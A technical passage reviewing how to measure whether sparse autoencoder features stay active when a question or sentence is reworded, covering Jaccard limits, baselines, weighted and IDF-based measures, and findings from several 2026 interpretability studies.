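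The same paper sets the score to 1 when both sets are empty, since the formula would otherwise divide zero by zero. With a JumpReLU autoencoder, where every feature can fall below its cutoff, that convention could give two unrelated questions a score of 1. Leaving such pairs out and reporting how many there were is better.

### Baselines that match how often features fire

A score can also be misleadingly low, because features that fire rarely have few chances to coincide. Mendoza-Smith (2026) shows how to correct for this in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, which tests whether a compact type of autoencoder finds different features from a standard one. For each of the compact autoencoder's features, he took the set of tokens on which it fires and looked for the standard feature with the most similar set. If the best match had a Jaccard similarity below 0.1, he called the feature novel.

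In the most compressed version he tested, 85% of features were novel by this definition. When he replaced each feature's list with 20 random lists of the same length, 97% of the features were novel, so a rare feature will usually count as novel whatever it detects. He also compared two standard autoencoders trained from different random starts, and 68% of the features in one had no match in the other. The compact design therefore accounts for only about 17 percentage points, the difference between 68% and 85%, which is a much smaller effect than the 85% suggests.

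The same method works for questions. A researcher with 200 questions can record how often each feature is active across them, then build artificial active sets in which each feature appears with its recorded frequency. Suppose paraphrases score 0.60, real unrelated questions score 0.25 and the artificial sets score 0.18. Common features then account for 0.18 of the 0.25 baseline, and the other 0.07 comes from features that tend to be active together, perhaps because many of the questions are about places. The paraphrase score should still be compared with the full 0.25.

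*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) shows how hard a score is to interpret without a baseline. The study matched each of 12,288 features from a Mamba model to the feature from a Pythia model with the most similar pattern of activity over the text. The scores for these best matches ranged only from 0.234 to 0.411, and the study classed features below 0.25 as "alien" or structural. But two unrelated features that each fire on 40% of positions would score 0.25 by chance, and picking the best of many candidates raises the chance score further. The paper acknowledges that it had no baseline distribution and that its categories only describe the observed range.

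### Where counting features misleads

Even with a good baseline, the first problem with a Jaccard score is that it depends on the sizes of the two sets. If the original wording activates 20 features and the paraphrase activates those same 20 plus 20 more, all the original features are still active, but the score is 20/40 = 0.5. The score cannot exceed the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger. TopK autoencoders avoid this problem by keeping the number of active features fixed. With JumpReLU or BatchTopK, the sets can easily differ in size, for example when the paraphrase has a more complicated ending.

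The Jaccard score doesn't depend on how strongly each feature is active. Suppose the same three features are active on both wordings, with strengths of 10, 1 and 1 on the original and 1, 1 and 10 on the paraphrase. The score is 1.0, even though the strongest feature on the original is barely active on the paraphrase. The score can also be too low, which is probably the more common error. If 15 strong features (strength 10) stay active while five weak ones (strength 0.5) are replaced by five other weak ones, the score falls to 15/25 = 0.6, even though the strong features haven't changed.

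For factual questions, the most serious problem may be that the Jaccard score weights every feature equally. Suppose "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What is the capital of Canada?" each activate 20 features, and the only difference is that one has an "Australia" feature where the other has a "Canada" feature. Their score is 19/21, or 0.90. A paraphrase of the Australia question that changed only a feature for the opening word would also score 0.90 against the original, even though it asks for the same fact.

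Jaccard similarity also counts similar features as completely different. Suppose two wordings share 16 of their 20 features, and the other four in each set are near-duplicates, such as two slightly different features for national capitals. The score is 16/24 = 0.67, but it would be 1.0 if the dictionary had merged each pair of duplicates. The mismatched features can also be general and specific versions of one concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann et al., 2026) gives the example of "tennis" and "tennis racket". An image of a tennis racket should activate both features, but in the image dictionaries studied in the paper, specific features systematically weakened or switched off the general ones. If one question activated only "tennis" and its paraphrase only "tennis racket", the score would be the same as if the paraphrase had activated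 only "cricket".

Finally, the score rises when few features in the dictionary are ever active. In *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents*, Wu and Zhu (2026) trained an autoencoder on the messages that two AI models exchange as vectors instead of text. Only 50 of its 4,096 features were ever active. The sets of features active on nine tasks, including school mathematics, medical questions and programming, had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.906 (range 0.878 to 0.922).

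This is weaker evidence of a common vocabulary than it looks, because the sets had very little room to differ. If each task used a random 47 of the 50 live features, the expected score would be about 0.89, and with 48 it would be about 0.92. Wu and Zhu warn that saturation may have inflated their scores, because each task's set combines the features from many messages. They call for measures that reflect how often each feature fires, and for random comparison sets of the same size. A study of reworded questions should therefore also report how many features are active on at least one of its prompts.

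### Measures that repair one problem at a time

Retention answers the question most people have in mind when they ask whether features survive a rewording:

$$R(A\to B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|}$$

In the example with sets of 20 and 40 features, the share of features retained is 1.0 from the original to the paraphrase and 0.5 in the other direction, which shows the asymmetry. The weakness of this measure is that a paraphrase with a very large active set will retain almost any feature of the original.

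*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* reports that rare features active on a text remained active on its paraphrase 69.0% of the time, but were also active on a paraphrase of some other text 45.2% of the time, a difference of 23.8 points. A modified autoencoder, which the paper calls "rank-stability", raised the first figure to 75.5% and the second to 50.7%, so the difference grew by only one point. Most of the gain in the first figure came from features firing more readily on paraphrases in general.

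The overlap coefficient is a symmetric alternative, which divides by the size of the smaller set:

$$O(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{\min(|A|,|B|)}$$

Dividing the number of shared features by the size of the smaller set removes the cap that unequal set sizes put on the Jaccard score. But it overstates similarity when one set is tiny, since a set of just two very common features would score 1.0 against a set of 40 that contains both.

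To include strengths, let $u_i$ and $v_i$ be the activations of feature $i$ on the two wordings. Weighted Jaccard similarity divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones, and cosine similarity measures the angle between the two lists of activations:

$$J_w(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i\min(u_i,v_i)}{\sum_i\max(u_i,v_i)}\qquad\qquad \cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_iv_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

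Weighted Jaccard and cosine similarity both reduce the influence of weak features near their cutoffs. If every feature is half as strong on the paraphrase as on the original question, weighted Jaccard falls to 0.5 while cosine similarity stays at 1.0, so the choice between them depends on whether a change in overall strength should count as a difference.

The choice of score may not always matter. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) used these three kinds of score to follow features during a model's training and found that the choice did not significantly affect its conclusions. But it tracked large changes over a whole training run, and differences between paraphrases could be small enough for the measures to disagree. The invented cases above show how far apart the scores can be. Where no strengths were specified, every active feature has a strength of 1.

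| Invented case | Jaccard | Retention | Overlap coefficient | Weighted Jaccard | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 features inside a set of 40 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Same features, strengths exchanged | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Five weak features replaced | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.999 |
| Four features replaced by near-duplicates | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
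| "Australia" replaced by "Canada" | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Top-$k$ overlap is another way to limit the effect of weak features. It compares only the $k$ strongest features on each wording, here written $T_k$:

$$O_k(u,v)=\frac{|T_k(u)\cap T_k(v)|}{k}$$

Both lists have the same length, so differences in size no longer affect the score. The score still depends on a cutoff, however. If two rankings differ only in the order of their tenth and eleventh strongest features, their top-10 overlap is 0.9 instead of 1. Results for several values of $k$ would show whether the conclusion depends on the cutoff.

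None of these measures helps with the last row of the table, or with features that fire on everything. Yang and colleagues borrowed a remedy from text search, inverse document frequency, which gives rare items more weight. If feature $f$ is active on $\mathrm{df}(f)$ of $N$ texts, they multiply its activation by

$$\mathrm{idf}_f=\max\!\left(0,\ \log\frac{N}{1+\mathrm{df}(f)}\right)$$

before taking the cosine. With 200 questions, covering 50 countries and four relations, a feature for Australia might fire on four questions and receive a weight of 3.7. A feature for capital cities would fire on 50 and receive 1.4, and a feature for the final question mark would receive zero. The same weights can go into the Jaccard formula. If the Australia and Canada questions share ten features of weight zero and nine of weight 1.4, and differ only in the country feature, their score drops from 0.90 to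 about 0.63.

In their experiments, the weights raised the correct candidate's average reciprocal rank (1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on) from 0.25 to 0.77 when they matched Russian terms to English ones from conference databases. In one case, the Chinese word for "fee" had to match "fee for conference". The correct answer ranked 40th without the weights, when the supposed notation feature supplied 53% of the similarity, and first with them, when a feature for fees and payments supplied 88%. Across ten tasks, features active on more than 1% of the Pile's tokens contributed 56% to 91% of the unweighted similarity and at most 6% of the weighted one. Applying the same weights to a random dictionary helped much less, so the gain depends on learned features as well as on rarity.

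A rare feature can still respond to wording rather than meaning. In the cross-language tasks, about a quarter of the weighted similarity came from features that Yang and colleagues classed as responding to a particular word or script. A rare feature for the word "capital" would get a high weight whether the question was about cities or banks. The weights also depend on the reference questions. If all 200 are about capitals, the capital-city feature is active on every one and its weight is zero, so the measure can't show whether rewording preserves the relation. The reference questions should therefore cover many relations.

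Near-duplicates need a different repair, one that looks at what the features contribute. Each feature has a decoder direction $d_i$, and two features that push the reconstruction the same way have directions with a high cosine similarity:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{d_i\cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert}$$

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) uses this to compare the dictionaries of two autoencoders, with 0.7 as its main threshold. It counts matches in three ways. One-way matching requires only that a feature's best counterpart pass the threshold, so several features can match the same one. Mutual matching requires each feature to be the other's best counterpart. Greedy matching pairs the most similar features first and uses each only once.

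When two wordings are read through one dictionary, greedy matching seems the natural choice for the features that appear in only one set. In the near-duplicate example, it would pair all four leftovers and raise the agreement from 16 to 20 out of 20. The result depends on the threshold, so it should be reported with the figure for unrelated questions at the same threshold. Features with similar directions can also differ in meaning. A feature for Australia and one for New Zealand might point in quite similar directions, and treating them as equivalent would hide the difference that a factual question depends on.

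The remaining option is to weight features by what they do to an output. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, do this for a simple classifier that reads the features and scores whether a prompt is safe. Because the classifier is linear, the change in its score splits exactly into one contribution per feature:

$$\Delta z=\sum_f w_f\,(v_f-u_f)$$

Here $w_f$ is the classifier's coefficient for feature $f$. A feature that rises by 5 with a coefficient of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the score, while one that falls by 1 with a coefficient of 2 subtracts 2, so the smaller change has four times the effect. Mei and Ma altered prompts by adding irrelevant context, wrapping them in a format or making small edits. They found that the average size of the feature changes correlated only weakly with how far the classifier moved towards an error. Large coefficients were not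 a good guide to a feature's contribution either. In Gemma 3 4B, the features with the largest coefficients contributed 0.110 on average, compared with 0.240 for features chosen because they changed strongly and consistently.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* uses a simpler measure of this kind. Its "effect retention" compares the total contribution of the originally active features on the paraphrase with their total contribution on the original. For rare features it was 73.5%, slightly higher than the 69.0% retention by count. The features that dropped out may have been mostly weaker ones, but features that stayed active and grew stronger could also explain the difference. This measure describes contributions inside the autoencoder, and Mei and Ma's describes a classifier they trained. To weight features by their effect on the model's own answer, a researcher would have to change the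 features and observe what the model does.

### What a high or a low score permits one to infer

A paraphrase score well above the score for unrelated questions suggests that both wordings activate many of the same dictionary features at that layer and token, and that features that fire on everything do not account for all of the overlap. To conclude that the shared features follow the fact, the researcher also needs a lower score for the reworded question about another country. A narrow dictionary could fail that test even if the language model distinguishes the two countries. If the dictionary has one feature for "country" and none for Australia or Canada, both questions can have identical active sets.

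A low score is harder to interpret because it has more possible causes. If retention is high, the paraphrase has probably just activated additional features. If weighted Jaccard is high, the changes are mostly among weak features. If matching features by decoder direction restores the agreement, the likely cause is near-duplicate features. If all these measures stay close to their values for unrelated questions, the dictionary probably represents the two wordings with different features at that point in the model, though the model's own vectors may not differ as much.

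For a single pair of questions, the lists of active features are more informative than any score. In the example that opened this section, 14 features stayed on, six dropped out and six appeared, which gives a score of 0.54. That score is compatible with a stable representation of the fact if the six that dropped out respond to "What is" and the preposition "of", but it is not good evidence of one if they include the features for Australia and for capital cities.

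## How much overlap have researchers measured?

Most of the useful numbers come from Karne's study, which compared the active sets of 300 ordinary sentences with those of their paraphrases and translations, using the features at the final token in every layer of Gemma-3-27B. His texts are statements, not questions, so his results can only suggest what to expect for the two Australia questions.

Karne wanted to change one property of a text at a time. Serbian helps because its speakers use both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed table converts one into the other without loss. The conversion changes the script but not the language, wording or meaning.

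The sentences come from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations, and average about 21 words in English. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased the English versions under instructions to vary the vocabulary and structure but keep names, numbers and technical terms exactly the same. It then translated each paraphrase into Russian and Serbian. Native speakers corrected 9% of the Russian paraphrases and 29% of the Serbian ones, both higher shares than in English. The study also paired each sentence with an unrelated one of similar length in the same language.

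| Pair of texts | What differs | Mean Jaccard |
|---|---|---|
| One Serbian sentence in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | script | 0.73 |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian translations of one sentence, both in Cyrillic | language | 0.50 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | everything, including meaning | 0.13 |

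With about 22 features active, a score of 0.63 means that roughly 17 stay active after an English rewording and five are replaced by others. That is about 77% retention, somewhat higher than the 69% that *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* found for rare features.

The script comparison helps put the 0.63 in perspective. The two Serbian texts have the same words in the same order, yet their score of 0.73 means that three or four of 22 features still change. The Cyrillic version uses about five more tokens per sentence, but that difference accounts for only about 3% of the variation in overlap. So a score of 1.0 is probably unrealistic for any two texts made of different tokens, even if the model treats their meaning as identical.

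*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script over Linguistic Structure* (Karne, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) found much less overlap between scripts. When a language normally written in a non-Latin script is romanised, it activates a largely different set of features. The paper's explanation is that models rarely see romanised text, so romanising makes a text unusual as well as changing its letters, whereas Serbian speakers use both alphabets. If that is right, a clumsy paraphrase could lose features because it is odd, even if it keeps the meaning. That would be another reason to ask human judges whether a reworded question sounds natural.

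Karne gives no score for unrelated English sentences to compare with the 0.63, which is a serious omission. The 0.13 can't serve as that comparison because it comes from texts in two languages. He has released his dataset, which includes the unrelated English partners, so the missing score should be easy to calculate.

### Depth, dictionary and model

Overlap changes markedly with depth in the other comparisons, but not for English rewording. Overlap between scripts stays high until it drops sharply near the output. Overlap between Serbian and Russian is high in the early layers and declines through the second half of the model.

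For an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, the overlap drops in the first layer or two, then rises to a peak of 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. The early drop fits the earlier point about punctuation, since English and Russian sentences usually end with the same full stop. The peak is not far below the 0.63 average for a paraphrase in English, so at that depth, changing the language and alphabet as well as the wording reduces the overlap only a little more than changing the wording alone.

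Karne repeated the analysis with different settings:

- **Width.** A dictionary of about 262,000 features, 16 times as wide, gave curves of nearly the same shape but lower scores throughout.
- **Sparsity.** Autoencoders with more active features produced larger and noisier sets, with the four comparisons in the same order.
- **Pooling.** Averaging over tokens also preserved the order, but the scores moved erratically from layer to layer.
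- **Model size.** Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-12B showed the same broad pattern, though the curves for the smallest model were noisier.

Karne also tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, using autoencoders from a different project with about 32,000 features. Their developers trained them with TopK at 50 active features, then converted them to JumpReLU. The curves had similar shapes, but the scores were lower. Script overlap averaged 0.48 instead of 0.73, and overlap between English paraphrases stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. Karne reports that script overlap was still the highest, but with an average of 0.48 it can't have been far ahead of paraphrase overlap.

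These checks support the general pattern much better than they support any particular number. For example, an overlap of 0.50 for reworded factual questions in Llama-3.1-8B would not show that questions are less stable than sentences, because Karne's sentences score about the same in that model. To compare the two, a researcher would have to run ordinary sentences through the same model and dictionary.

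### Features whose labels describe content

An average over all active features mixes those for topics with those for punctuation and grammar. Karne's second analysis comes closer to the features that matter for a factual question. It uses labels from Neuronpedia, a public website where a language model writes a short description of each feature based on the texts that activate it most.

Karne first selected features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. He then used a second language model to remove features whose labels described spelling, formatting or a particular language instead of content. For each remaining pair of feature and sentence, he checked whether the feature also fired on the sentence's English paraphrase.

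At layer 16, about a quarter of the way through the model, these features missed the English paraphrase 14.8% of the time (95% interval 12.4% to 18.6%). The miss rate was 9.2% at layer 31, 9.1% at layer 40 and 7.3% at layer 53 (5.8% to 9.0%). In Gemma-3-12B the range was similar, from 15.5% at the earliest tested layer to 10.0% at the last. In Gemma-3-1B the rate rose from 9.0% to 15.2% before falling to 5.9%, so it does not always fall with depth.

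These rates almost certainly understate how often content features drop out, because the test included only features that had fired on the Russian paraphrase, which is a translation of the English one. Karne's average scores imply that about 23% of all active features drop out after an English rewording, and that about 56% stay active after the change to a Russian paraphrase. If the features in that 56% fail to fire on the English paraphrase 10% of the time, the other features must fail to fire on it nearly 40% of the time. The 40% is a rough estimate because it combines averages from different layers and treats the content-labelled features as typical of all those that stay active in Russian.

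The selection may also explain the improvement with depth. An average of 16 features per sentence fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase at layer 16, but fewer than 10 did at layer 53, so the selection was stricter at the deeper layer. If features in general became more reliable with depth, the overlap between English paraphrases should also rise, but it stays flat.

Unlike the Jaccard scores, this analysis includes a comparison with unrelated English. At layer 16, the content-labelled features fired on 85% of English paraphrases and 22% of unrelated English sentences. At layer 53, they fired on 93% and about 6%. These differences are large, so the features respond to something the two wordings share. However, the 6% figure is uncertain. It rose to about 18% when Karne repeated the analysis with labels from Gemini, and the intervals around all the figures for unrelated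 sentences are wide.

Of the 16 features per sentence that survived at layer 16, fewer than four had a label describing content. Each of the others survived in about 25 of the 300 sentences on average, compared with fewer than four for a content-labelled feature. Some of these others would also fire on unrelated text, so the overlap has to be compared with the baseline. By layer 53, about half of the surviving features had content labels.

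Feature labels are imperfect evidence of content. Karne examined 60 cases in which a feature failed to fire on a Serbian version of a sentence. The label fitted the feature's most activating texts at least partly in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was present in the missed sentence in only 58%. One feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, but not on one Serbian version. That miss is hard to describe as losing the concept, since the sentence was not about emergency preparedness. Karne was the only judge of these cases, and he did not run the same check on misses of English paraphrases.

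### Specialist features that rarely carry over

A series of posts on the forum LessWrong seems to contradict Karne. *A black box made less opaque part 2* studied GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, using 241 matched groups of texts in seven categories. Its sequel, *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, used the same texts and added Google's Gemma 2 9B. Most groups express one idea in three forms, such as "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight".

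The sequel reports on "specialist" features for each form within a category, which fire strongly on texts of that form and rarely on texts from other categories. The symbolic and verbal versions of arithmetic would share specialists if these features followed meaning, but they mostly had different ones. The mean Jaccard similarity between the lists of specialists for two forms was 0.151 in GPT-2 Small and 0.181 in Gemma 2 9B, and about a third of the 19 pairs shared no specialists. The post concludes that specialists detect syntax rather than meaning.

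The way the specialists were chosen could explain part of this result, though the comparison texts do not. When a feature was scored for symbolic mathematics, the comparison excluded verbal forms of the same mathematics, so a feature was not penalized for firing on both forms. If anything, this exclusion helps features that follow the topic.

The categories are a bigger problem. A specialist has to fire on many texts of one form, so it must respond to something those texts share. The texts in the "formal" category cover laboratory work, statutes and statistics, but share a formal style. Their "plain" versions lack that style, which leaves little for a common specialist to detect. The social-media and conversational categories also mix subjects, and the forms in the "non-English" category are Spanish, French and German. These four categories supply 12 of the 19 pairs. A feature for Japan or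 for the number three could not qualify as a specialist in any category, because too few of the texts mention it.

The lists are probably also too short to show that features switch off. In the post's worked example, each form has five specialists, so one shared feature gives a score of 0.11 and two give 0.25. A general arithmetic feature could be active on every arithmetic text and still be missing from both lists because five narrower features rank above it in each.

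The post compares its scores with 1.0, the score that perfect detectors of meaning would reach. A more useful baseline is the score for two forms from different categories. That score should be close to zero, because firing on other categories counts against a feature as a specialist. A score of 0.15 may therefore be evidence of some shared meaning, and it is much weaker evidence that features depend on wording than the post suggests.

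### Whole feature vectors group by topic

The same post reports a different pattern when it compares all features and their strengths. In GPT-2 Small, the average cosine similarity was 0.503 between different forms of one topic and 0.137 between different topics. In Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 0.825 and 0.695. (These figures are from the post's summary table. Its text gives 0.93 and 0.80 for Gemma, which is the same gap.) A permutation test, which shuffles the labels to estimate the gap expected by chance, gave $p<0.0001$ for both models.

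The two findings are compatible because specialists are the features most selective for one form, while cosine similarity over the whole vector depends mostly on the strongest features, selective or not. The 20 most active features overlapped by 18.9% across the forms of a topic in GPT-2 Small and by 60.3% in Gemma.

The Gemma figures call for some caution. Between 7% and 38% of the features in Gemma's sparse autoencoder were active on each text, which is unusually high for a sparse autoencoder, compared with about 1% for GPT-2 Small. Having so many active features raises the overlap between any two texts and probably explains why even texts on different topics had a cosine similarity of about 0.7.

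The post and Karne also report their strongest results at different depths. Of the four Gemma layers that the post tested, only the last showed clustering by topic, while Karne's overlap between English and Russian peaks in the lower-middle layers and then declines. All four of the post's layers are past the middle of the model, so the post could have missed an earlier peak like Karne's, but that does not explain why clustering appears only in the last layer tested. The studies used different models, texts and measures, and any of these could explain the difference.

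Clustering by topic is a very weak test for factual questions because questions on the same topic, such as "Eight minus three" and "Five times three", can have different answers. The test would also count it as a success if questions about the capitals of Australia and Canada activated the same features.

A design that comes closer to separating them appears in work on personality. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, wrote pairs of sentences that describe the same situation in the same grammatical structure but with opposite behaviour, such as outgoing and withdrawn. They kept the features whose frequency of activation differed most between the two sides:

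$$\Delta f_i=\big|P(f_{i,\text{pos}}>0)-P(f_{i,\text{neg}}>0)\big|$$

Features for sentence structure should fire equally often on both sides, so they would not be selected. The same method could select features for a country, using pairs such as "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What is the capital of Canada?" But it would select a feature for the word "Australia" as easily as one for the country, so researchers would still need to check that the selected features fire on wordings not used to select them.

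### The semantic persistence score

*On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) provides more measurements of English paraphrases, on much longer texts. The researchers asked whether a developer could hide the use of a text in training by paraphrasing it first, and they used autoencoder features to check that the paraphrases kept the meaning.

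Their semantic persistence score divides a document into $K$ passages of prose and averages the cosine similarity between the feature activations of each passage, $u_k$, and those of its paraphrase, $v_k$:

$$\text{persistence}=\frac{\cos(u_1,v_1)+\dots+\cos(u_K,v_K)}{K}$$

Three language models paraphrased documents from five sources, including Wikipedia, scientific papers and the discussion site Hacker News. With features from layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2B, the score averaged 0.67, ranging from 0.53 for Hacker News posts paraphrased by Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.77 for medical papers paraphrased by DeepSeek V3.2. Two other layers of Gemma-2B averaged 0.72 and 0.73, and several layers of two smaller models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M, gave about 0.63.

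If all features were equally strong and both sets were the same size, a score of 0.67 would correspond to a Jaccard similarity of about 0.50. Real features vary greatly in strength, so one score cannot be reliably converted into the other, and 0.67 does not necessarily indicate more overlap than Karne's 0.63.

The selection of paraphrases also raises the scores. The procedure paraphrased each document up to three times, stopping early if an attempt scored at least 0.60 and shared few words with the original. Otherwise it tried a closer or freer paraphrase, as needed, and finally kept the attempt that best combined a high score with few shared words. Paraphrases that changed the features a great deal were therefore less likely to be kept. The scores from other layers and models are a little more trustworthy, because the procedure selected paraphrases using only the scores from layer 12 of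 Gemma-2B.

Ertan and colleagues treat a high score as a sign that the meaning was preserved. This assumes that features follow meaning, which is part of what a study of reworded questions has to test. Interpreting the score also requires a baseline from unrelated passages. In the LessWrong figures, different topics scored 0.14 in GPT-2 Small and 0.70 in Gemma 2 9B, so a score of 0.67 would be impressive against the first baseline but mean very little against the second.

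The kind of text probably affects the persistence score more than the number of repeated words does, though shared words may explain some of the differences between sources. Across the 15 combinations of source and paraphrasing model, the correlation between the persistence score and the overlap in wording is about 0.7, calculated from the published table. Hacker News posts, for example, were low on both. But within the arXiv and PubMed papers and the Wikipedia articles, the model that reused the most wording had the lowest persistence score.

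The most relevant result for factual questions comes from a second version of the paraphrases, which had placeholders instead of names, numbers and dates. The average score in layer 12 of Gemma-2B fell from 0.67 to 0.56. For Wikipedia articles, which contain many such details, it fell from 0.69 to 0.50, and in one layer of GPT-2 Small it fell from 0.64 to 0.35. Names and numbers therefore seem to account for a large part of the overlap between paraphrases. However, the placeholders are themselves unusual text and could have activated features that lowered the score further.

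### What is missing for factual questions

None of these studies compared which features are active when a factual question is reworded. In the LessWrong series, *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* came close. It included prompts such as "George Washington was born in" and "So Washington was born way back in", which should both lead to 1732, but used them to test whether the strength of a specialist feature predicts a correct completion. Mei and Ma also altered prompts, but theirs were about safety.

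Overlap is probably higher for reworded questions than for Karne's sentences. A reworded question usually keeps the name of its subject, and a name like "Australia" makes up much more of a seven-token question than of a 21-word sentence. Two wordings of a question also tend to end the same way and to prepare the model for the same short answer.

But a short question also has fewer words, so replacing "capital" with "seat of government" changes a larger share of the text. After the full stop of a news sentence, the model predicts how the next sentence begins, while after a question it predicts how the answer begins. The features at the end of a question may therefore reflect the expected form of the answer as well as the fact. Karne's results come only from the final tokens of news sentences, and they don't indicate which of these effects would be larger.

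Researchers could test for feature reuse directly with ParaRel, a collection of templates that Elazar and colleagues built. Each template is a statement with a blank, so a model that reads from left to right could use only those that end with the blank. Filling two "capital of" templates with Australia and then with Canada would give four prompts, enough to calculate the effects of the fact and of the wording separately.

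## Why does a feature switch off when only the wording changes?

Karne's average for English paraphrases implies that about 23% of active features switch off after a rewording. The simplest cause is that a feature was only just active on the original wording, so a slight change in its score switched it off.

### A small shift near the cutoff

Take a TopK autoencoder that keeps the five highest-scoring features, and suppose it gives these invented scores to the two Australia questions:

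| Invented feature | "What is the capital of Australia?" | Rank | "Which city is Australia's capital?" | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 6.10 | 1 | 6.00 | 1 |
| capital cities | 4.80 | 2 | 4.70 | 2 |
| question about a place | 3.00 | 3 | 3.10 | 3 |
| short answer expected | 2.20 | 4 | 2.10 | 4 |
| government | 1.32 | 5 | 1.30 | 6 |
| cities | 1.29 | 6 | 1.35 | 5 |
| travel | 0.04 | 7 | −0.03 | 7 |

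The government feature is on for the first question and off for the second, although its score fell by only 0.02. The cities feature's score rose by 0.06, which put it in fifth place. No score changed by more than 0.1, but the Jaccard similarity between the two sets of active features is 4/6, or 0.67.

Some TopK autoencoders also apply a ReLU after the selection, so a feature needs a positive score as well as a high rank to be active. If this one kept seven features instead of five, the travel feature would be selected on both questions but active only on the first. It would be inactive on the second because its score there is below zero, not because another feature displaced it.

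*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* treats these as two separate kinds of dropout and describes the first with a margin. If $a_i(z)$ is the score of feature $i$ on the activation vector $z$, its margin is

$$m_i(z)=a_i(z)-a_{-i,(k)}(z)$$

where the last term is the $k$-th highest score among all the other features. With $k=5$, the government feature has a margin of 1.32 − 1.29 = 0.03 on the first question, and the Australia feature has a margin of 4.81. A paraphrase changes the margin by some amount, and the feature drops out if the margin becomes negative. If those changes follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

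$$\Pr(\text{drop})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{-m_i(z)-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=0.5$, a feature with a margin of 0.03 drops out 48% of the time, one with a margin of 1 drops out 2% of the time, and the Australia feature practically never does.

### Allowing more active features

The researchers tested this account mainly on GPT-2 Small. GPT-4o paraphrased short web texts, with instructions to keep the meaning but change the words and sentence structure, and people reviewed the results. For each text, the researchers averaged the model's layer-8 vectors over all tokens and passed the average through a TopK autoencoder. They then measured each feature's sensitivity:

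$$S_i=\mathbb{E}_{x:\,A_i(x)=1}\;\mathbb{P}_{x'\sim \mathrm{Para}(x)}\big[A_i(x')=1\big]$$

Here $A_i(x)=1$ means feature $i$ is active on text $x$, and $x'$ is a paraphrase of $x$. Sensitivity is the chance that a feature stays active on a paraphrase, averaged over the texts that activate it.

The study sorts features by how often they fire. Common features are active on at least half of all vectors, medium ones on 5% to 50%, and rare ones on 0.5% to 5%. It leaves features below 0.5% out of these averages because they have too little data. In the largest dictionary, that removes about 74% of the features that ever fire, so the "rare" group excludes the rarest features.

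The researchers trained autoencoders with every combination of three dictionary widths and three values of $k$, the number of active features, to find out whether width or $k$ mattered more. The table gives the average sensitivity of rare features at each setting.

| Setting varied | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active features, $k$ (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

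Sensitivity fell by almost 15 points as $k$ rose, while width barely affected it. Reconstruction improved over the same range of $k$, with the error falling from 1.35 to 0.89 at the largest width. Choosing $k$ by reconstruction error alone would therefore favour the less stable autoencoder.

The paper attributes the loss to scores being close together near the cutoff. The gap between the lowest selected score and the highest rejected one was below 0.01 in 10% of cases with $k=32$, 27% with $k=64$, and 54% with $k=128$.

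Part of the decline may have a less worrying explanation. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 adds up to 96 weaker features to the active set and to the sensitivity average. These features are closest to the new cutoff, so rewording can switch them off more easily. A feature ranked 20th, meanwhile, can now drop further in rank before it switches off. Average sensitivity could therefore decline even if every strong feature became more stable. Comparing only the 32 strongest features at each value of $k$ would help separate the effect of adding weaker features from changes in the strong ones.

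The crowding account is also hard to reconcile with negative scores. The paper reports that at large $k$ the last selected score is often below zero. In those cases every feature with a positive score is already active, so a feature switches off because its own score has fallen below zero.

When width and $k$ increased together, rare features fell from 0.650 to 0.585, and medium features fell just as much, from 0.683 to 0.617. Common features fell less, from 0.998 to 0.956. The paper describes the loss as falling on rare features while common ones hold, but it would be more accurate to say that it fell mainly on rare and medium features.

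The absolute level of sensitivity is also uncertain. For the same width and $k$, the paper reports 0.585 in its main comparison, 0.454 in an appendix table and 0.467 on a larger set of new texts, so comparisons within one test are more reliable than any single value.

As noted earlier, rare features were active on paraphrases of other texts 45.2% of the time, even though a rare feature is one that fires on at most 5% of vectors. This is probably because the study seems to have estimated frequency on single tokens but tested the features on averages over whole texts, where some of them must fire far more often. The results may therefore carry over poorly to questions whose features are read at the final token.

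### How well distance from the cutoff predicts dropout

The researchers also divided the selected features into eight equal-sized groups by their margin on the original text. In the group nearest the cutoff, 94.1% were missing from the paraphrase's active set. The share was 67.7% in the fourth group, 8.0% in the seventh and 0.6% in the group farthest from the cutoff.

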